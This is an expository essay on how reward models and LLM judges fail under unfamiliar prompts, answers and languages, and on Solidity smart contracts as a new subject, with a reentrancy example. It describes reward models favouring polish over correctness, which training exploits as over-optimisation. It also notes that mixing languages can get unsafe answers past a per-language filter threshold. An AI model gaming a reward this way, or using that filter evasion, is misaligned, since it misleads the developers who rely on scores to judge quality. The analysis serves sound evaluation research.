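Training all the way to this solution multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share of right answers rises from 60% to 99.8% if the correctness cue works, and falls to 17% if it doesn't. A smaller penalty $\beta$ makes both changes larger.

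The example is harsh because every wrong answer is more polished than every right one. If polish were unrelated to correctness, selection without the correctness cue would leave the share of right answers at 60%, and the developer would use computing power without changing that share.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained one language model against reward models of different sizes and found that presentation could outweigh content in the scores. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, scores tended to rise because the answers got longer, while length stayed much more stable with one of 72 billion. Training with the small reward model also produced results on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers, that looked substantially worse once the grading corrected for style. The team's usual recipe takes its prompts from the reward model's own training data, so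 this probably happened on familiar prompts.

### Measured losses in accuracy

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) is the clearest attempt to separate prompt shift from response shift, and one of the oldest. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI measured a reward model's accuracy on the same translated prompts and answers that they used to test the energy score. The prompts were texts to summarise, and the reward model had to pick the summary that people preferred.

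| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward model lost about a tenth of its advantage over guessing when the prompts were translated and about three-tenths when the answers were translated. Its calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell slightly when only the prompts changed but rose when the answers changed.

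Translation changes a prompt's language but not its subject, so we can't conclude from the two-point drop that a new subject would cause an equally small drop.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they had expected, and they conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This is probably because the models make little use of the prompt. That is a concern, since a good summary has to match its source, and a reward model that does nearly as well without the source is probably judging the summary by how it reads.

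Other experiments compare an ordinary reward model with one that developers get as a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the human comparisons. The trained model then defines a reward implicitly,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

so an answer scores highly if training has made it more likely.

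Lin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models on the same comparisons. On familiar data the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model doing better in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the ordinary model did better in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit one was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The implicit model also did worse in separate tests of prompt shift (from Reddit posts to news articles) and response shift.

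The implicit reward's weakness carried over to the language model trained with it. Lin and colleagues used each reward to continue training a small model on a new set of prompts, then compared its answers with GPT-4's. After two rounds, the model trained with the ordinary reward model won 13.9% of comparisons, against 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit reward. Both the prompts and the model's answers had changed, though, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the prompts.

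Razin and colleagues have since found that the implicit reward isn't always weaker. They built both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them once on general chat and once on maths.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
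| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The ordinary reward model trained on maths was nearly perfect on maths but no better than chance on chat and code. This drop is much larger than in the translation experiment, and closer to what a developer should worry about when users bring a new subject. The change in prompts can't account for all of the drop, because the answers and the standard for judging them changed too. Each maths pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, while each chat pair contained a better-liked and a less-liked answer.

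The fall from 75.2% to 62.1% is also hard to interpret because the maths and code pairs may be easier or harder than the chat pairs. The implicit reward's accuracy rose on the maths and code pairs, so they can't be harder for every kind of reward model.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows a reward relying on a superficial cue. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and wrote four answers that agreed, which always counted as better, and four that disagreed. The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward both learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on new prompts of the same type. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the ordinary reward model still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. It had learned particular words, and training had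 pushed the scores of other words for agreement in the wrong direction.

### What newer benchmarks add

RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, pairs each prompt with a right and a wrong answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor, on which reward models scored about 20 points lower on average. About 70% of the new test's 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages that people had sent to the WildChat chatbot. Unfamiliar prompts could explain the drop, but the lower scores alone don't establish that.

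Much of the drop in reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 probably comes from its format. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there is only one wrong answer. Suppose a reward model ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time, which is 17 points lower even with the same prompts. In practice the drop would be somewhat smaller, because a right answer with a high score tends to beat all three wrong ones.

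The prompts are also new only in that nobody had published them, and many may concern subjects that the reward models' training data covers well. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some reward models to the first RewardBench, which would also make their scores drop on any replacement.

The best reward model on Malik and colleagues' list scored 98.4% on keeping to the question and 96.7% on safety, but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as to avoid a certain letter. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the same benchmark for surface features that give away the label. In the questions about keeping to the question asked, length and formatting marked out wrong answers. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals appeared on only one side, presumably among the right answers, because each prompt has one refusal and three answers that comply. In the questions about precise instructions,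 none of the 95 features tested was significant. Reward models therefore scored highest where a shortcut was available and lowest where the search found none. Precise instructions may simply be harder to check, but we'd expect this pattern from reward models that rely on presentation.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adjusts to what the user asked for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts, each making a different answer the best one. In a task on the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal answer, and a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the long, casual one.

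Because the same four answers appear under all four prompts, a reward model that ignored the prompt would always pick the same answer. It would be right exactly 25% of the time when choosing among four answers and 50% of the time when choosing between two. Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best scored 49.3% with four answers and 70.0% with two, so even the best made only limited use of the prompt. The 21-point difference also supports the suspicion about RewardBench 2, since only the format differs.

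Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. The reward model with the best score on pairs ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Sometimes the order may have changed only by swapping the two worst answers, which would rarely matter. Still, a reward model whose ranking changes when a user rephrases a request seems unlikely to do better when the user changes the subject. RMGAP doesn't test changes of subject directly, because its prompts come from existing English benchmarks for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and language models wrote the final versions.

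### When unfamiliar prompts enter training

A reward model's accuracy on ready-made pairs of answers imperfectly predicts its effect in reinforcement learning, where the language model's answers move towards whatever scores well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, a version of Tülu 3, with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. All the decent reward models raised that average to about 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

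The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the setup. Results dropped significantly when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts for reinforcement learning. They dropped even more when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, and some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the language model at all. The collections differ in their answers and judgements as well as their prompts, so we can't attribute the whole loss to prompt shift. A developer couldn't have predicted these drops from the reward models' benchmark scores.

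When Wang and colleagues added prompts unfamiliar to the reward model, training often became unstable or even collapsed, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading scores. They therefore used only prompts from the reward model's training data, a set of 82,000 comparisons. This comes from their account of how they chose their data, not from a controlled experiment, and they don't say how unfamiliar the prompts were or how many runs failed.

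Wang and colleagues also removed prompts about maths and competitive programming, where a verifier gives more reliable rewards. In early experiments, leaving the maths prompts in had lowered the model's score on AIME25, a maths competition, by 2%. The final reward model scored 98.4% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, but the team still didn't use it to train the model on maths. A reward model can rank nearly all ready-made pairs of answers correctly and still overrate some unusual kind of wrong answer, which reinforcement learning will train the model to produce.

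Wang and colleagues say that larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers from the model in training, but they don't say this about unfamiliar prompts. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, they needed several techniques to stop training from collapsing early, which extended the stable part of a run from 350 steps to 950. With the 72-billion-parameter model, training was stable without these techniques. They also found that smaller reward models gave more weight to an answer's style than to its overall quality. In terms of the invented score, a larger reward model probably detects correctness on more subjects and gives polish less weight.

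*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, reports a similar problem. Prompts with detailed instructions and prompts for agents were unsuitable for this stage of training because the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, couldn't reliably judge whether an answer met complex requirements. RewardBench 2 did point to this weakness, since the reward model picked the right answer to only 50% of the benchmark's questions on precise instructions. But checking complex requirements is difficult on any subject, so the cause may have been difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

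### What the generalisation bounds cover

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a system can do in use than in training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive one for models trained with a reward model. The part that concerns shift is

$$\big|\text{average reward error in use}\big| \le C \sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{d_{\text{use}}}{d_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

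$L$ is the reward model's average squared error on data like its training data, with rewards between 0 and 1. The ratio compares how common a given prompt and answer are in use with how common they were in training. If nothing has shifted, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so $C$ is also 1. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for prompts and one for answers, so the effects of the two shifts multiply in the bound.

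Suppose a subject makes up 5% of traffic. If it made up 1% of the reward model's training prompts, the prompt factor is only 1.08, so the guarantee barely weakens. At 0.1% of the training prompts the factor is 1.8, and at 0.01% it is 5.1. If the subject was absent from the training prompts, the factor is infinite. Tang and colleagues have to assume this never happens for their proof to work, so the bound gives no guarantee for a subject that is new to the reward model.

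The figure of 1.08 applies to the average over all prompts. For the new subject alone, which makes up 1% of the training prompts, the factor is $1/\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. If the reward model's typical error in training was 0.1, its average error on the subject could be as high as 1 under the bound. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so no error can be larger than that, and the bound is uninformative here.

The bound also doesn't account for similarities between subjects. A reward model that can apply what it learned about tax to pensions gets the same guarantee as one that can't, so real losses may be far smaller than the bound allows. Developers can't easily calculate the bound either, because $L$ measures error against people's true reward, which comparisons between pairs of answers don't reveal.

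### Are the answers the real problem?

Much of this evidence suggests that reward models have more trouble with unfamiliar answers than with unfamiliar prompts. Translating the answers reduced the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' reward model three times as much as translating the prompts did. In Razin and colleagues' experiment on agreement, new prompts made no difference, but new wording in the answers made the implicit reward fail. Training also makes the answers drift when the prompts stay the same, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising as real quality falls, to this drift.

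An unfamiliar prompt does harm only if it changes how the reward model scores the answers relative to one another. If it raises or lowers all their scores by the same amount, comparisons between the answers don't change, because they use only the differences. The shift also cancels out in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning, because their method subtracts the average score of all the answers to the same prompt.

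New prompts usually bring new kinds of answer. LeVine and colleagues could change the prompt and keep the answer familiar because an English summary of a French article looks like any other English summary. But when the subject changes, say from tax to pensions, a good answer has to change too. Even Lin and colleagues' test of prompt shift changed the answers somewhat, since summaries of news articles are about the news. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) defines each domain of preferences as having its own prompts, answer styles and labelling procedures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise lists unfamiliar domains separately from unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers.

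Correctness also depends on the prompt and the answer together. "Yes, within 30 days" may be right for one pension scheme and wrong for another. Even if every word of that answer appeared in its training data, a reward model still needs information about the scheme in the question to judge whether the answer is right.

I think the objection is right that the reward model goes wrong when it scores the answers, but a user's new subject can be what makes those answers hard to score. None of these experiments measures how much of the loss on a new subject comes from the prompt and how much from the new answers, and for most subjects it would be hard to change one without the other.

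Which new comparisons a developer should collect depends on whether the model's answers or the users' prompts have changed. If training has changed the answers, people can compare the answers the model now gives to the old prompts. But those comparisons won't cover a new subject that users have brought.

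## What happens when prompts arrive in a language missing from fine-tuning?

Prompts can change language without changing subject. Splitting a restaurant bill takes the same arithmetic whether the user asks in Burmese or English. Burmese is among the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT by OpenAI's counts, so this kind of shift is already common.

A model can often answer a prompt in a language that barely appeared in its fine-tuning data, such as Burmese. Similarly, InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English.

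### Why skills carry over between languages

The usual explanation is that pretraining leads a model to represent similar meanings in similar ways, whatever the language. The same weights have to predict text in every language, and internal features that work for several languages reduce errors in all of them. Fine-tuning then changes what the model does with those features. If a request for a polite letter produces nearly the same internal values in Malay as in English, English examples of polite letters should improve the Malay letter too. Razin and colleagues' formula for reward models similarly implies that training on an English pair affects the score of a Malay answer only to the extent that the model's lists of numbers for the two overlap.

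Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, measured how close a model's internal values for a text lie to the average for English. LLM judges were more likely to prefer a machine-made version of a text over a human one when the machine-made version lay closer to that average. This correlation fits the idea of a shared space in which English has a special place, but it doesn't show that overlap between languages in that space causes skills to transfer.

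*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tests transfer more directly, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Training in English alone raised scores by 6.1 points in English and by an average of 1.9 points in 17 other languages, all of which improved. Bengali and Japanese gained more than four points, while Portuguese and Vietnamese gained only 0.4, so languages more similar to English didn't always gain more.

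Training in another language sometimes helped more. The experiments also varied a language reward, apparently given for reasoning either in the training language or in English. Training on Swahili prompts raised the average over all 18 languages by 3.9 points with the English reward and lowered it by 1.2 points with the Swahili reward. Telugu showed the same pattern (up 3.1 with the English reward, down 2.6 with the Telugu one), though Japanese did slightly better with the Japanese reward. If the reward did work this way, a model can learn from prompts in a rare language and still do best when it reasons in English.

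### Where transfer stops

*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. It classed Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource, meaning plenty of training text exists, and the other eight, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, as low-resource. The maths column in the table gives the percentage of school problems solved. The reading column scores how closely the words of an answer match the correct passage in a text.

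| Model | Maths: English / high / low | Reading: English / high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 87.9 / 85.2 / 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 / 96.4 / 95.4 | 87.1 / 84.3 / 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 / 91.7 / 83.6 | 85.5 / 79.9 / 73.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 / 67.3 / 38.8 | 71.1 / 62.9 / 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 / 78.3 / 36.2 | 71.9 / 48.5 / 37.9 |

Qwen2.5 7B solves nearly all the problems in English, so it can do the arithmetic, but it fails on most of them in the low-resource languages. The strongest models lose only about three points. But school maths is easy for them, and their scores above 95% give little evidence of how much they would lose on harder work.

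These languages are rare in web text as well as in fine-tuning data, and developers rarely say which languages their fine-tuning covers, so we can't tell from the losses what fine-tuning alone would fix. Pretraining seems to matter a great deal. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. That share ranges from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian and Dzongkha. The gap between common and rare languages is shrinking with successive models.

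The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was still large for some models in spring 2026. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated texts through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. Errors can build up along a sequence, so scores would probably drop less with a single translation.

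Some of the ability that models seem to lack in a user's language is present but hard to use in that language. Han and colleagues gave models the same maths and science problems with instructions to reason either in English or in the language of the problem. Reasoning in English worked as well or better throughout, and it helped most in low-resource languages. The instructions to reason in English were also written in English, while the others were translated, so part of the gain may have come from models understanding English instructions better. There was a similar effect in summarisation. When SEA-LION v4, a model adapted to Southeast Asia, summarised an English article in English first and then translated the summary, its score rose by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones.

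### What goes wrong in the answers

A model can mistake a word for one in a related language. In Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, "lawas" means "week", but in neighbouring Cebuano it means "body". Han and colleagues found failed solutions to Ilocano maths problems that had switched to the topic of health. This wasn't the most common error, but it is hard for a user to understand.

The reading test asks models to copy an answer word for word from a passage, but in Burmese and Khmer, four of the five models compared often gave answers that weren't in it. Han and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some are harmless. Models often wrote Western digits where the passage used the language's own numerals, which counts as an answer missing from the passage even if the number is right.

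A model can fail to follow the same instruction in every language. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 65.8 on reading in low-resource languages because it tended to paraphrase instead of copying. It also paraphrased in English, where it scored 73.8, so most of its deficit against Gemini has little to do with language.

A model can write fluent text in a language despite a weak command of its grammar. Burkert and colleagues asked models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The ungrammatical sentences broke rules that English lacks, such as Finnish vowel harmony. The best model scored 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement, and most of the models' mistakes were accepting ungrammatical sentences. The linguists had kept the items that were hardest for current models, so the result doesn't mean that models miss most ordinary mistakes, but it does suggest that they are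 poor at finding errors in their own Finnish.

Researchers have paid much less attention to tone. The judges in M-GATE were told to ignore differences in register, and maths tests are marked only on the final number. Javanese, for example, has separate vocabularies for speaking to friends and to people owed respect, but a model would lose no marks on either kind of test for using the wrong one.

### Judges give rare languages higher scores

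A developer who can't read Burmese might have a reward model or an LLM judge grade the answers. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested this approach by translating RewardBench's pairs of better and worse answers, and found that reward models performed significantly differently in English than in other languages. They did better where the translation was good and where the language had more resources. LeVine and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall in three European languages, mostly when the answers were translated.

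In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges and four reward models matching prompts and answers in the 23 languages that the two benchmarks cover, then compared their scores. Scores tended to be higher in lower-resource languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest, and their scores had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the amount of web text in each language.

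The effect persisted in two newer judges. GPT-4.1 mini's average scores differed by about 0.6 points between the most and least generously scored languages. For Qwen3 32B, the difference was 0.7 points on difficult chat prompts and 1.3 on safety prompts.

All these scores are for the worse answer in each pair, which Zhou and colleagues chose because its scores vary more. This choice leaves two possible explanations. The evaluators may add a bonus to everything in Hindi, or they may miss more of the flaws in bad Hindi answers, which would raise the scores of bad answers but not those of good ones. The reward models' scores give some support to the second explanation. They varied most from answer to answer in English, as we'd expect if the models can more easily tell bad answers from very bad ones in English.

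Zhou and colleagues suspect that uncertainty raises the scores. Rewards were higher in languages where the answers surprised the underlying language models more. But within a single language, more surprising answers to chat prompts often got lower rewards, and the language still helped predict the score after the researchers accounted for surprise, so the cause remains unclear.

"Lower-resource" is also relative here. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, notes that none of M-RewardBench's languages is low-resource and adds Bengali and Kazakh for that reason. Any claim that the trend continues to Lao or Fijian would be a guess.

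Evaluators can mostly still rank answers within a language. Zhou and colleagues describe accuracy on pairs as above 90% and stable, but averaged over chat and safety prompts in all 23 languages, only one of the eight evaluators exceeds 90%, and the others range from 80% to 88.5%. Ties also count as correct, which inflates accuracy for judges that can give only five different grades. Hebrew is the clearest exception. On chat prompts, one reward model's accuracy fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, barely better than guessing, and another's fell from 99% to 74%.

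### One threshold for every language

Suppose a developer shows users only answers that score at least 3.5. If a judge gives the same weak answer 3.2 in Italian and 3.7 in Hindi, only Hindi speakers will see it. If the judge also scores decent answers 0.5 higher in Hindi, one could pass in Hindi with 3.9 but fail in Italian with 3.4. Raising the threshold to protect Hindi speakers would remove even more decent Italian answers.

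Zhou and colleagues measured the first half of this problem. For each reward model and type of prompt, they set a single threshold that half of the worse answers would pass across all languages. With one of the Skywork reward models, 23% of the worse answers to safety prompts passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although the model picked the better answer of a pair 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Across the four reward models, the gap in pass rates between the most and least favoured languages averaged 43 percentage points on difficult chat prompts and 37 on safety prompts. They scored only the worse answers, so they didn't measure how many good answers the threshold would reject. Some of the worse answers to safety prompts aren't harmful, since some of the prompts test for needless refusals.

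When reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, a bonus they all share cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if the answers are in different languages, so the model could earn a higher reward by answering an English question in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

The simplest correction is to subtract from each score the amount by which its language's average exceeds the overall average. This cut the average gap in acceptance from 33.4 to 11.6 points. That may slightly overstate the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have tested the corrections on the same answers they used to calculate them. Some of the gap remains because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because some answers gain more than others from a change of language.

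A developer also has to calculate the correction from matching answers. In real traffic, Hindi and Italian speakers ask for different things, and the model may answer one group worse. Subtracting an average taken from that traffic would erase this difference in quality along with the bias.

The correction also depends on knowing which language a prompt is in. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the results as English. Under the English threshold, 75% of the bad answers passed instead of the intended 50%. They present this as a way to attack a filter, but many bilingual people mix languages innocently.

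### How often judges contradict themselves

An average shift can also hide verdicts that change in both directions. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five datasets, each with the same material in several languages (25 languages across all five), and treated each language as a separate rater. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

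where $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same answer that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Fu and Liu report an average consistency of about 0.3 for the judges, but the values in their main results are lower, averaging 0.24 when judges said only whether an answer was correct and 0.17 when they graded it from 1 to 5. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages. Aya Expanse, a judge trained specifically for many languages, was no more consistent than the others.

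A low kappa doesn't always mean frequent contradictions. Every answer in the study was a reference answer, so a perfect judge would accept them all. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on one reading test but got a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, chance agreement is already about 95%, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o got a higher kappa of 0.54 on summaries but accepted only 65.6% of them, which works out to agreement of about 79%. About one in five of its pairs of verdicts conflicted, compared with one in 25 for GPT-3.5 on the reading test. For Llama 3.3 on translations, about two in five conflicted.

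These judges are from 2024 or earlier, but researchers have relied on similar ones with little checking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers, published by November 2025, that used such judges on several languages or on rare ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English, where checking was least needed. Ten papers used only GPT models as judges. The review also cites Hada and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. That fits the direction of the shift Zhou and colleagues found.

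The review recommends that developers test a judge in every language they plan to use it in, have people grade at least a small sample, and record who those people are and how well they know the language. It also advises keeping older automatic measures where they work, since comparing an answer with a reference text can catch a reply in the wrong variety of a language. Finally, it recommends checking cultural knowledge and specialist subjects separately, because a judge may handle Bengali text well but still make mistakes about Bengali customs or law.

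### Training judges in more languages

Three of Zhang and colleagues' judges start from the same model, Qwen3 8B, so their results can be used to roughly compare two remedies. The first judge is the plain model. The second, mR3, was trained on multilingual examples of judging with written-out reasoning. The third, DIBJudge, was trained on the same data, using a method for removing a bias towards machine translation.

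| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| mR3 | 90.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| DIBJudge | 91.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The multilingual examples added about 2.5 points on M-RewardBench, and the new method added almost three more.

Zhang and colleagues detected the bias by showing judges a human text and a version machine-translated into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders and counted only cases where the judge chose the same text both times. GPT-4o preferred the translated version more often in languages with fewer resources. DIBJudge splits its internal representation of an answer in two. One half learns to estimate how close the text is to English and how predictable it is to the model given an English translation. The verdict uses only the other half, which training discourages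 from carrying the same information. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the bias by 80% on reading passages, 56% on open-ended instructions and 75% on summaries.

Better accuracy on pairs doesn't show that the scores have become comparable across languages. Zhou and colleagues tested M-Prometheus, a judge trained for multilingual use, and its average score still ranged from 2.50 in Italian to 3.18 in Hindi.

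*CroCo* (2026) trained models in seven languages on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which could be in different languages. Results were best when the prompt was in the preferred answer's language. When it was in the rejected answer's language, results got worse in six of the seven languages, by as much as 4.7 points in French. This makes sense, because such pairs reward a model for replying in a language the user didn't choose.

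In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) use contradictions between a judge's verdicts in different languages to improve the judge without training it. The judge translates a case into four languages and gives a verdict and reasons in each. If fewer than 80% of the pairs of verdicts agree, the judge sees all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, up to three times. A single dissenting verdict lowers agreement to 50%, so any disagreement triggers another round.

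On a test of everyday causes and effects, this method raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 85.5% to 88.6%. Their kappas rose from about 0.18 to 0.27. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B gained 1.4 to 6 points on six tests. A simple majority vote across languages was much less reliable, and it cut Qwen's accuracy on the cause-and-effect test from 58.6% to 49%. The reasons seem to help more than the number of votes. The method takes several times as much computation as a single verdict. After three rounds, the judge's verdicts kept becoming more consistent but less accurate.

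### What translated tests leave out

Most of these results come from translated tests. Han and colleagues paid professional translators and told them to stay close to the original and add no explanations. This keeps the questions comparable across languages. However, a Lao speaker's own questions might concern Lao schools, land or relatives, mix in some Thai, and use spellings that no translator would choose. Han and colleagues warn that translated questions may favour models trained on a lot of translated text. If a judge also scores machine-translated wording higher, a developer could end up choosing the model whose answers sound most like translations.

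Results on MM-Eval, which Zhang and colleagues included partly to cover text from native speakers, suggest that a translated test can hide differences between models. GPT-4o and Qwen3 8B score almost the same on the translated M-RewardBench (85.8% and 86.1%), but on MM-Eval GPT-4o scores 71.9% and Qwen3 8B scores 82.2%. The two tests also differ in their languages and tasks, so native writing may explain only part of that ten-point gap.

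## What do smart contracts show about a new technical subject?

Programming languages can be missing from fine-tuning data too. Developers write most smart contracts in Solidity, a language made for them, so a question about a smart contract can involve both a new subject and a new language.

A smart contract is a program that a developer publishes on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep identical copies of. Once published, the contract pays out money according to its code, without anyone approving each payment. On Ethereum, the blockchain in most of this research, anyone can run a contract's functions by sending it a transaction. The developer usually can't change the code after publishing it. Some contracts get round this by passing every request to a second contract that the owner can replace, but the developer has to plan for that from the start.

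### Why general coding skill is not enough

Loops and conditions work in Solidity much as they do in Python, but mistakes are harder to undo. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite this theft in a study for Anthropic. They also found a contract whose developers had written a function to help users estimate their rewards, but left out `view`, the word that marks a function as read-only. Each call therefore increased the caller's balance as well as returning an estimate.

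Ethereum also charges a fee, called gas, for every instruction a contract runs. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that inefficient code can use so much gas that the transaction fails. For example, a loop that pays interest to every customer might work with ten customers but fail with ten thousand.

Solidity also changes from version to version. *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of expert-written contracts for versions 0.4 to 0.8. In a sample of 300, only 40.7% of the experts' contracts compiled into code that the blockchain can run, compared with 84.5% of the contracts that GPT-4o mini wrote for version 0.8. Many of the experts' contracts presumably failed only because they needed an older compiler. A new version can also change what a line does. Since version 0.8, a subtraction that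 would take a balance below zero cancels the transaction, whereas in earlier versions the result wraps round to a very large number.

### Two withdrawal functions

The order of operations matters most when a contract sends money. In this constructed example, two functions each let a customer withdraw everything they have deposited. One updates its records before it pays:

```solidity
function withdraw() external {
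    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
}
```

The other pays before it updates its records:

```solidity
/// Withdraws the caller's full balance.
/// Stops if the payment fails, so records always match payments.
function withdraw() external {
    // Look up how much the caller has deposited
    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
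    // Send the money and confirm that it arrived
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok, "Payment failed");
    // Record that the caller has been paid
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

Apart from the comments and the error message, the two functions contain the same statements in a different order. The version that records the withdrawal before paying is safe, but the one that pays first lets a caller withdraw twice.

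Suppose a caller has deposited 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the contract also holds 10 ether for other people. If the caller is an ordinary account, both versions send 1 ether and set the caller's balance to zero. But the caller can also be another contract, and sending money to a contract can run that contract's code. In the pay-first version, that code runs while the balance is still 1, so it can call `withdraw` again and receive a second ether. In the record-first version, the balance is already zero when the second call comes, so the contract sends nothing more.

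Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. In 2016, it cost the DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts, about $60 million.

The compiler version could change the outcome too. If the last line of the pay-first version subtracted the amount instead of setting the balance to zero, the second subtraction would take the balance below zero. Version 0.8 would then cancel both payments, while an older version would let the caller keep them and record an enormous balance.

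A hurried labeller could easily prefer the pay-first version, because it explains every step and its order looks right to anyone who marks bills as paid only after paying them. In the record-first version, `require(ok)` cancels everything the function has done if the payment fails, including the change to the balance. A labeller has to know this about Ethereum to choose correctly, because otherwise the record-first version seems to risk wiping out a customer's balance without paying them.

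A general reward model could make the same choice by rewarding the comments and the error message, as with the polished but wrong answer about pensions. A developer can check for this by moving the comments to the record-first version and scoring both versions again. If the preference moves with the comments, it isn't based on the order.

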